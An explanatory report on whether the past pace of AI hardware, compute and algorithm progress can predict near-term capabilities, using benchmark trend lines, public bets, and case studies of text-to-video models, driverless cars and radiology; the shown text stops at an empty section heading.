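# Can the past pace of AI hardware and algorithm progress predict near-term AI capabilities?

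## The two arguments from past speed

Artificial intelligence (AI) has changed quickly since about 2020, and many forecasts for the near term, up to about three years ahead, are based on that speed. In February 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented Sora, a system that turns written descriptions into video. Fortune (2024) described such video as "impossible a few years ago" and took the system as a sign of the "exponential pace" of the field. Readers of such stories easily conclude that, because AI overcame this limitation so fast, it will soon overcome its current ones too.

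People use past progress to predict near-term AI capabilities in two ways. One is to look at how long particular limitations of AI lasted. The other is to extrapolate from quantities that researchers measure year after year, such as the computing power that goes into a new model. People often use both arguments together, but they rest on different evidence, so a person can reject one and accept the other.

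### The argument from obstacles

An obstacle is a specific thing that people publicly said AI systems could not do at a given date. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Obstacles that sceptics named fell within months or a few years.
2. Those obstacles are a fair sample of the things AI could not do.
3. Today's obstacles are of the same kind.
4. So today's obstacles will fall about as fast.

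A bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and one of his readers, Vitor, illustrates the argument. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could produce striking pictures but could not follow complicated instructions. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such faults to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor replied that the fault showed that DALL-E 2 lacked any internal model of the world, and that fixing it would take something close to full human intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least three prompts had produced one image that was right in every detail.

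Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that professional data labellers credited Google's Imagen with one prompt out of five in September 2022, and DALL-E 3 with two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model got all five, each on the first try. Alexander won the bet, but the models took three years to succeed, not the few months he had first expected. He draws the general lesson that each time people have said a task needs real understanding, AI has managed it with better pattern-matching. He therefore thinks the remaining gap to humans is a difference of degree, which is premise 3.

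In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Marcus conceded the bet but disagreed about what it showed. He argued that a public prompt can enter the training data and that developers can build extra examples to fix that one fault, so success on five old prompts does not show that a model can generally assemble a whole from its parts. When he asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed in four consecutive attempts. Alexander had found a similar failure with a prompt about a fox, a raven and a newspaper headline, but expected better planning to fix it. Marcus predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

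The two men agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about when an obstacle counts as overcome, which is a dispute over premise 1. Marcus's point about training data also casts doubt on premise 2, because famous obstacles attract effort that obscure ones do not. The sample may also suffer from a selection effect, because people remember obstacles that have been overcome more readily than those that remain.

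Researchers disagree more deeply about premise 3. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, treats it as arguably the central disagreement in forecasting artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some researchers think present methods will get there with more computing power, more data and modest improvements, while others think those methods lack something that more of the same cannot supply. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds that language models have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity for planning. If he is right, forecasters can learn little about how long planning will take from the time it took to put the lipstick on the fox, whereas they can learn a good deal from it if Alexander is right.

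### The argument from trend lines

Today's leading AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In training, developers run huge quantities of text, images or other examples through the model and adjust those values step by step to improve its output. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

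Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a better method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with five times the compute and methods three times as efficient has fifteen times the effective compute. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks, to track what models can do. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it can't measure further progress.

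With these terms the argument runs:

1. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown at steady rates.
2. Capabilities have followed them.
3. The causes of this growth will persist for the forecast period.
4. So a forecaster can continue the capability line to the date in question.

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports in its November 2026 count that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in total. For capabilities, forecasters most often cite a trend line from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

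In *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr describes how people come to trust straight-line extrapolations. In his experience, hardly anyone is argued into it. People make their own forecasts, the line's predictions turn out better, and after this happens a few times they come to trust it. He offers this more as an illustration than as evidence, but it is a fair account of why the argument has gained ground among people who follow the field closely.

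### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Charts of these quantities usually have a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

Suppose compute starts at 1 unit and grows fivefold a year, to 5, 25, 125 and then 625. On an ordinary axis one metre tall, the five points sit 1.6 millimetres, 8 millimetres, 4 centimetres, 20 centimetres and 1 metre above zero. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, with 1 at the bottom, the points are 25 centimetres apart vertically and form a straight line. A straight line on such a chart therefore indicates exponential growth, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

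Experienced forecasters make this mistake too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that he had been treating a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had not fully taken in that, on a logarithmic curve, it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To turn it into yearly growth, divide twelve by the doubling time in months, which gives the number of doublings in a year, and raise 2 to that power:

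yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.71 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. One that doubles every 4 months doubles three times a year and grows eightfold. Conversely, fivefold annual growth is about 2.32 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months. Some authors prefer to measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

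Over three years, doubling every seven months gives a factor of about 35, while doubling every four months gives a factor of 512. The last column of the table assumes that each rate holds for three years, which is premise 3.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.5× | 3.3× |
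| Time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| Training compute, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5× | 125× |
| Time horizon, faster pace from 2024 | 4 months | 8× | 512× |
| Time horizon, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | about 1,000× |

The three rows for the time horizon come from successive readings of METR's data. METR (2026) gives the 7-month figure for its original set of tasks and warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the set contains. The 3.6-month figure is from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 4-month pace appears in a blog post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which extends both this pace and the 7-month one, and jokingly calls doing so irresponsible. At the 4-month pace, AI systems can do a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027, and at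 the 7-month pace by the end of 2029. This two-year difference, in a forecast of under five years, comes entirely from the choice of which past period to extrapolate.

### Disputes over the trend premises

Few critics deny that training compute has grown enormously, but not all inputs to AI progress have grown steadily. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on. Sarma and colleagues note that companies keep many of their techniques secret, which makes algorithmic efficiency harder to measure.

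Premise 2, that capabilities have followed the inputs, attracts more criticism, much of it about what the capability line measures. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that such a line was hard to draw because benchmarks saturate almost as soon as they appear, and scores on a new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the old one. METR avoided this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time they take a human expert. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people whose working times set the scale were a very small and biased sample. joelbkr, who works at METR, suspects that its tasks have come to resemble the ones developers train their models on. If so, the progress is real but covers a shrinking share of the tasks people want done.

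Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with company data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He finds that the length of tasks AI handles inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

Other evidence raises the opposite problem for premise 2, because capabilities have sometimes sped up when compute growth did not. In November 2026, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI models helping with the research. A defender of the trend argument can answer that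 this help raised algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute did accelerate. That may be true, but it would mean that the rates in premise 1 were not steady.

Premise 3 concerns the future, and there are arguments on both sides. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the recent pace to resources that already existed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: chip factories that could switch products, graphics chips that suited AI, and vast amounts of digital text. Some of those advantages will run out. A post on *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 figure still works out to tenfold a year. Todd's early-2025 forecasts often assumed a pace about halfway between the old and the new, but progress continued at the new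 pace.

### Test scores, abilities and effects on society

Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different things. Some predict the score the best model will get on a certain benchmark by a certain date. Others predict what models will be able to do on tasks that do not come from a test, or how AI will affect society, for example by changing employment or productivity.

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's practical abilities. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Lee's explanation is that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas office work often depends on other people and on goals that shift along the way.

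Effects on society can lag much further behind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so such long lags may not recur. Even so, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

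The arguments from past speed, one based on AI overcoming past obstacles and the other on the growth of compute, are about AI systems' scores and abilities. A forecast of social effects also needs premises about cost, law and the habits of organisations, which neither argument includes.

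## Text-to-video: which obstacles fell, and how fast

People who argue that AI's current limitations will not last often point to text-to-video models such as OpenAI's Sora. Video may be an unusually favourable example, because it attracts a lot of money and viewers forgive small errors. But it is a good test of the claim that obstacles were overcome within months or a few years, because people recorded what the models could not do and the dates of later releases are public.

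### How a text-to-video model works

A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, usually 24 or more per second. Ten seconds of high-definition video contain about 500 million pixels, too many for a model to handle one by one. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, a review by an Nvidia researcher on yenchenlin.me, explains how current models get around this.

A separate network, the encoder, first compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers. Nvidia's Cosmos encoder shrinks it eightfold in height, width and time, so each grid position stands for 512 pixels and the 500 million pixels become about a million positions. A matching decoder turns the grid back into video at the end.

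The model that generates the video uses diffusion on this grid. In training, developers add random noise to compressed videos and adjust the model until it can recover the originals with the help of their captions. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's prompt, until a clean grid remains.

While it removes noise, the model also has to keep the frames consistent. It divides the grid into patches, each covering a small area for a short time, and uses attention to let each patch draw on information from other patches. Many early systems saved computation by linking a patch only to the rest of its own frame and to the same position in other frames. If a person's head moved, the patch that now contained the head had no direct link to the head in the previous frame. CogVideoX, an open model from 2024, links every patch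 to every other. This takes a lot of computation, because doubling a clip's length doubles the number of patches and quadruples the number of pairs.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, both from autumn 2022, applied diffusion directly to pixels and produced short, low-resolution clips. Google's Phenaki, from the same months, compressed the video first. It could make a clip of any length by generating new frames from the previous ones, and could follow a series of prompts that told a story. None of the three was open to the public.

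In March 2023 Alibaba published ModelScope, a model anyone could download. It made clips about two seconds long, and people remember it mostly for a grotesque clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. Moore (2024), in *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year*, counted 21 public video products by the end of January 2024, most of which made clips of three to four seconds.

OpenAI presented Sora two weeks later, on 15 February 2024, with high-definition clips of up to a minute. ChatGPT subscribers got access on 9 December. Malay Mail's *OpenAI releases Sora AI video generator to public* (2024) reports that the public version made clips of up to 22 seconds, that basic subscribers could make up to 50 a month at standard definition, and that early reviewers found its realism inconsistent. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated speech and sound effects along with the video.

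Since then the leading model has changed often. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranks models by blind votes, in which people pick the better of two videos generated from the same prompt without knowing which model made which. The company converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Around June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had a rating of 1,211, against 1,000 for Seedance 1.5 Pro, which came out three months before Seedance 2.0. Under the usual Elo formula, viewers would prefer the newer model about 77% of the time.

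In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its H3 model, the trained values that let others run it. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3* reports that ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips with sound, on the same day. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. At the end of November ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜*, a weekly round-up of rankings, ranked it first for video with a score of 1,540, while Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 were fifth to seventh. OpenAI, whose demonstration had started the boom, closed developers' access to Sora over the summer, according to Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026).

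These rankings show which model people prefer at a given moment, but they are a poor measure of how fast models improve. The Decoder's *Runway’s Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* (2025) reports that Gen-4.5 led Artificial Analysis' ranking a year earlier, on 30 November 2025, with 1,247. The difference between 1,247 and 1,540 does not measure a year of progress, because the two scores come from different rankings and an Elo rating depends on which other models are ranked.

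### When an obstacle starts and ends

Measuring how fast an obstacle fell requires choosing a start date and an end date. The start could be when researchers first ran into the problem or when someone publicly listed it. The end could be when a developer first showed a solution or when ordinary users could depend on one. Release dates are public, but they give only the earliest possible date for dependable use, since a product can be on sale long before it works reliably.

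Moore's list is the most useful starting point for video because it came out just before Sora. Moore is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so the list reflects an investor's optimism, but it is specific about what was missing. It named control over what happens in a scene, consistency from frame to frame, and length as the core unsolved problems, and said that no one had solved character consistency.

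| Obstacle | Named | First shown | On release to users | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips beyond a few seconds | January 2024 | February 2024 | December 2024 | Leading models make 15 to 30 seconds at a time |
| Flicker and warping | 2023 | February 2024 | December 2024 | Flicker largely gone; hidden objects could still vanish in late 2025 |
| Sound | January 2024 | 2024 | May 2025 | Standard |
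| Hands | 2022, for still images | December 2024 | No clear date | Occasional faults |
| Legible text | 2022, for still images | By March 2026 | By mid-2026 | Short text works; perfect accuracy does not |
| Same character across shots | January 2024 | 2024 | By mid-2026 | Works from reference images, with lapses |
| Plausible physics | January 2024 | In part | Not yet | Still stands |
| Cost per clip | 2022 | No single date | No single date | From $0.07 a second for a leading model |

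Clip length shows how much depends on the choice of dates. Moore asked whether models could make clips "beyond a couple of seconds", and OpenAI showed a one-minute clip 15 days later. Anyone who measures from the list to the demonstration will conclude that the obstacle fell in two weeks. Other choices, all defensible, give very different answers:

| Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's list, January 2024 | Sora's one-minute demonstration, February 2024 | 15 days |
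| Moore's list, January 2024 | Public release of Sora with 22-second clips, December 2024 | 10 months |
| First research models, autumn 2022 | Sora's demonstration, February 2024 | About 16 months |
| First research models, autumn 2022 | Public release of Sora, December 2024 | About 26 months |
| Sora's demonstration, February 2024 | One-minute clips from a leading public model | Over 33 months, not yet reached |

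If any long clip counts, whatever its quality, Phenaki had overcome the obstacle more than a year before Moore listed it.

The last row is a censored case: the obstacle had not fallen when the count was made, so its full duration is unknown. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026) gives 15 to 30 seconds as the usual range for leading models in mid-November 2026. Users can make longer videos by continuing a clip from where it stopped, as Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes. Developers may also be keeping single clips short because the computation needed for attention rises steeply with length, not because their models can't make longer ones. Either way, ordinary users of the leading models still cannot generate a single clip as long as the longest ones OpenAI showed in February 2024.

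A trend line for clip length is just as sensitive to its starting point. The length of publicly available clips grew from four seconds in January 2024 to 30 seconds in the summer of 2026, doubling about every ten months. Measured from Sora's 22 seconds in December 2024, the doubling time is about three and a half years. Measured from the one-minute demonstration, clip length fell by half.

### Flicker and consistent characters

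Researchers understood well why early models flickered. Captioned video was scarce, so developers started from models trained on still images, which were plentiful. The encoder and decoder had also been trained only on still images, and when they processed video one frame at a time, small differences between frames showed up as flicker. Video LDM (2023) added layers to the decoder that work across time and trained them on video, with a second network that learned to spot unnatural sequences.

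Warping was harder to fix. Moore reported in January 2024 that it was very common in all public models, and that any coherent clip longer than a few seconds was probably a restyled real video. Sora's demonstration two weeks later showed that one model could keep a scene coherent for a minute. By December 2025 Runway was describing a narrower fault in Gen-4.5, in which objects sometimes disappeared after something briefly hid them. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) lists the faults that Google still acknowledged in November 2026, and flicker is not among them.

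Video models can now keep a character the same from one shot to the next, mainly because users can supply pictures. MiniMax H3 accepts up to nine reference images, three video clips and three audio clips with a single prompt. Google says its newest model keeps faces, clothing and the text on packaging the same when the camera angle changes. But in May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), a summary for developers of what the model can and cannot do, still listed complete consistency through a series of edits as a challenge.

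So users can now get the same face in several shots if they have a picture of it and check the result. Moore had a larger goal, a Pixar-quality short film made from one or more prompts. Google's examples of what fits in 15 seconds are more modest: an advertisement or a short product explainer.

### Sound, hands and lettering

Sound is the clearest success on the list. In January 2024 people made silent clips with one product and added music and voices from others. Later that year Meta showed Movie Gen, a set of models that generate both video and audio. In May 2025, about 16 months after Moore described the problem, Veo 3 let paying users generate video and sound together. Sutter writes that by November 2026 customers expected built-in sound at a minimum. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* reports that the German company's model produces lip-synced dialogue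 in more than 14 languages.

In 2022, image generators were widely mocked for drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. Google showed progress in December 2024 with a Veo 2 clip of hands slicing a tomato. One good clip shows that a model can render hands correctly but not how often it does, and good measurements of that are hard to find. In May 2026, WaveSpeed's *Best AI Video Generator 2026* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells access to video models, still gave "hands morph at frame 90" as an example of the failures it records.

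On-screen text improved later and more abruptly. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report on its own model, gives Seedance 2.0 a score of 3.57 for short text, compared with 2.00 for the older Seedance 1.5 and 2.17 for Veo 3.1. For comparison, the best score for abstract prompts was Sora 2 Pro's 4.17. Companies have an interest in tests that favour them, but the other evidence also suggests that text was a weakness until 2026. Google acknowledged in its May model card that perfectly accurate text remained difficult. Weeks later, Google Cloud was advertising legible text and moving captions to business customers.

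### Physics

Moore described a typical failure of early 2024: a person walks down a street and then melts into the ground, because the model does not represent surfaces as solid. The faults Runway listed for Gen-4.5 nearly two years later are subtler. Doors can open before anyone pushes the handle, and actions succeed far too often, so a badly aimed shot still goes in. Google says that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash has trouble with fast sports and complex physics.

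Ordinary video benchmarks score how clear the picture is and how well it matches the prompt, so a sharp video of an impossible event can do well. In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure physical accuracy instead of relying on impressions. They wrote 600 prompts, each with a text-to-video and an image-to-video version, and generated ten-second clips with six models. They then used specialised vision programs to estimate the position, size, orientation and speed of the objects in each clip, and checked the results against physical laws such as the conservation of momentum and energy.

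The benchmark covers 46 aspects of a video, of which 25 are physical. It scores 17 of these by measurement alone, four with an AI model that watches the clip, and four with both methods. The researchers set thresholds by hand to turn the measurements into scores, then checked a sample against the judgement of ten human raters per clip and found broad agreement.

The table gives text-to-video scores out of 100. Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 are Alibaba models from 2025, and the other two are from summer 2026.

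| Model | Following the prompt | Geometry | Materials, light and heat | Motion | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |

Between Wan2.1 and Seedance 2.5, the score for following the prompt rose by 27 points and the score for mechanics by five, while the scores for geometry and motion hardly changed. The models got much better at showing what the user asked for but only slightly better at making it move realistically. The scores are not pass rates, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the videos were correct. The comparison mixes companies and covers only six models, none of them from Google, so it is weaker evidence than repeated tests of a single developer's models would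 be.

Materials are the exception, with a gain of 31 points. This category includes how objects deform, how light falls and how substances melt or freeze. Some of the improvement may be real, but Chen and colleagues also rely most on an AI judge here, because a program cannot easily measure such things. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with AI judges.

Meng and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,115 scenes from mechanics, fluids, materials, heat, electromagnetism and chemistry. Each scene comes with eight yes-or-no questions about what should happen, 8,920 in all, and half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50%. For a clip of someone cutting a tomato, the judge has to answer whether the knife touches the tomato, whether the tomato comes apart and whether the two pieces still look like the same tomato. Meng and colleagues tested three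 AI judges on videos from four open-source models. When they replaced the specific questions with a single general one about whether the video was plausible, the accuracy of all three judges fell to about 50%.

An older test, Physics-IQ, doesn't use judges. It gives a model the start of a real video and measures how well the moving areas in the model's continuation overlap with those in the real one. According to Chen and colleagues, the Physics-IQ paper acknowledges that this overlap is only a proxy for physical quantities.

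ByteDance's own results look more encouraging. In the *Seedance 2.0* report, the score for physical phenomena rose from 1.92 to 3.31 between two versions in about three months, and the score for physical feedback, which covers how objects respond to forces, rose from 2.46 to 3.62. Veo 3.1 scored 2.33 and 2.75 in the same categories. PVBench scores for mechanics, by contrast, changed little over more than a year. The two tests measure different things, and PVBench seems the safer guide for anyone who wants to use generated video to plan a robot's movements or simulate an accident. ByteDance's scores are more relevant to advertising, where a clip needs to look right.

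### Cost per clip

Unlike the other obstacles, price has no single moment when it is overcome. Computing cost held back the earliest models, and in January 2024 Moore wrote that users usually had to generate a clip several times to get a good one.

Around June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a minute of high-definition video with sound cost $30 with Sora 2 Pro, $24 with Veo 3.1, $4.20 with xAI's Grok Imagine and $0.30 with the little-known Agnes-Video-V2.0, which had the lowest rating in the table. Estimates of how much the price of video fell therefore depend heavily on which models one compares.

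A single developer's prices are a better guide. Google charged $0.10 per second for Gemini Omni Flash in mid-2026 and $0.07 for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November, a 30% cut. The maximum clip length rose from 10 to 15 seconds over the same period. A 15-second clip at 720p, a lower resolution than the one in Artificial Analysis' table, now costs $1.05. Some of the new features are free to try in Google's Flow and Google Vids (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Among open-weights models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* lists Pika H3 Flex, from October 2026, at $2.10 a minute.

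The list price understates what users pay, because many clips are unusable. WaveSpeed suggests dividing the price by the share of clips that pass. If one clip in four is good enough, each usable 15-second clip costs $4.20. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that early partners told xAI high quality was no use if generation was too slow and expensive for them to try again. Google's newest model lets users make a cheap draft and correct a detail with a follow-up prompt, which should reduce the number of full attempts.

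### Compute, data and design

Several of these gains came from new design. Neighbouring frames are mostly alike, so encoders could compress video in time as well as in space, which made longer clips practical. Attention across all patches helped with large movements. Around 2023 developers also replaced the older type of network inside diffusion models with the transformer, the design behind language models. This helped partly because labs could reuse the methods that language model developers had worked out for spreading training over many chips. Design also accounts for much of the reduction in the computation needed to generate video. The *‘video generation’ directory*, a bibliography on the website gwern.net, lists a 2025 paper that, according to its title, makes video diffusion 100 to 200 times faster.

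Better data also clearly helped. In tests for Stable Video Diffusion, a smaller, carefully filtered set of videos produced a better model than a larger, unfiltered one. Meta found that Movie Gen produced better motion when a language model wrote the captions for its training videos. Training on images and video together eased the shortage of captioned video. Detailed captions had already made image generators better at following prompts, and PVBench's biggest gains outside materials are also in following prompts.

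Compute's contribution is the hardest to determine. After Sora, many labs greatly increased model size, data and compute. Tencent studied how performance changed with scale for its 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo, and Meta trained a 30-billion-parameter model for Movie Gen. But OpenAI never published a detailed technical report on Sora, and Google did not disclose how it built Veo 2. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much of the jump from four-second to minute-long videos came from more compute. According to yenchenlin.me, rules for predicting performance from size were less developed for video than for language, possibly because designs were still changing.

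Progress in text-to-video gives only limited support to forecasting from trend lines. To predict the coming advance, a forecaster in January 2024 with an accurate estimate of growth in computing power would still have needed to know that a lab was about to combine that computing power with a transformer, a better encoder and a very large set of captioned videos.

### What people predicted

According to yenchenlin.me, the general view before February 2024 was that production-ready video models were still far off. That account was written afterward, when it was easy to remember others as too cautious. Moore's post is better evidence because it has a date. Moore compared AI video to GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, and reported that researchers and founders did not broadly agree on when video would have its ChatGPT moment. Moore also described the field as being at the start of a massive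 transformation, and expected video products to take over editing and other steps that users then did elsewhere. Google's newest model includes sound, editing and upscaling, so that prediction came true within three years.

When OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the technology would get "a lot, lot better", and an OpenAI employee warned viewers not to expect a feature film at the click of a button. Both statements were right. A 90-minute film takes 180 clips of 30 seconds each, and someone still has to choose and join them.

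The most informative disagreement in Moore's post is about how models represent space. Some people thought that video models would learn the relationships between objects from enough good data. Others were convinced that models needed a 3D engine, software that represents a scene as solid objects in space, to keep a clip coherent for more than a few seconds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's description of Sora included no such engine, and Sora's clips stayed coherent for a minute, so the sceptics were wrong about coherence. Their underlying worry, that a model trained on pictures would not learn how solid things behave, has held up better. More than two and a half years after Moore described a man melting into the pavement, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for following prompts but only 30.0 for mechanics.

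## Obstacles overcome in demonstrations but not in everyday use

The gap between a first demonstration and dependable everyday use was at least ten months for long video clips and has been far longer for driverless cars. This gap is also central to a dispute about how much work AI can do inside the companies that build it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations early on. In 2005 five vehicles with nobody on board finished a 212-kilometre desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In October 2010 Google announced that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

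That autumn the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent bet $500 on how soon consumers would have self-driving cars. Avent thought they would be ready before his infant daughter turned sixteen in 2026, so she would never need to learn to drive. Lee did not expect consumers to have them before the 2030s. Under the terms quoted in The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), Avent would win if, on that birthday, a person without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three to four hours later. National Review summarised Lee's reasoning as being that ambitious products take a long time to reach the market. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

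Avent lost because the terms required a trip of over 200 kilometres between two cities, which was still not available in March 2026. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Its passengers need no licence, so Avent would have won with more than five years to spare if the bet had been about a ride within one city.

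Waymo's service is also small. At the end of 2025 it had a few thousand cars, while the United States had more than 280 million registered vehicles. The cars are expensive to equip, and remote staff help when a car gets stuck.

Engineers rate driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Waymo's cars are at level 4, so they need no driver within a defined area and under defined conditions. A level 5 car could drive itself under all conditions. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a $10,000 wager, still open, between two programmers, Jeff Atwood and John Carmack. Carmack bet that people will be able to buy rides in level 5 cars in major cities by 1 January 2030, and Atwood bet against it.

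The best-known missed dates are Elon Musk's, and DSHR's Blog (2025) reprints a list of them. In December 2015 Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, expected complete autonomy in about two years. A month later he wrote that within about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. Musk sells cars, so his dates are poor evidence of what impartial experts believed at the time, but Avent, who had no product to sell, was also too optimistic.

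In June 2025, nine and a half years after Musk's first prediction, a Tesla drove itself from the factory outside Austin to its buyer, about half an hour away. Fortune (2025) reports that only invited riders, many of them fans with large online followings, could use Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin at that point. Traders on a prediction market gave Tesla less than a one-in-three chance of opening the service to all Austin residents in July.

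### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Townhall, an American opinion site, gives a stronger version of this much-quoted prediction, in which the profession itself would be gone within five years.

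The stronger version, that the profession is disappearing, is plainly wrong. According to Townhall, projections show the number of radiologists growing by about 26% over the coming decades, though over three decades that would be less than 1% a year.

In a June 2026 interview, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. The first was that demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people buy more of them when the price falls. The radiologist's time is a large part of the cost of a scan, so when AI makes reading faster, hospitals do more scans. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%, hospitals need the same number of radiologist hours when the number of scans rises by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

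Hinton's second reason was that he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a doctor who did not much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton thinks AI is now replacing that part of the work, and he estimates that around a hundred systems for interpreting scans have federal approval.

Since neither reason is that AI failed to learn to read scans, radiology is good evidence that forecasters can overestimate an ability's effect on employment, but weak evidence that the ability itself arrived late. Approval of a tool that helps radiologists does not show that the tool can work dependably without a radiologist, so it doesn't establish whether the ability arrived late.

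In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the business professor Ethan Mollick did not expect AI that beats experts on individual tasks to replace them soon, because a job consists of many tasks. He discusses a 2025 OpenAI test for which experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from their own industries, each taking an expert four to seven hours. Other experts then compared human and AI results without knowing which was which. The humans won narrowly, and the AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly. Mollick expected the next generation of models to win, but the test measured tasks one at a time.

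### Research work delegated to AI

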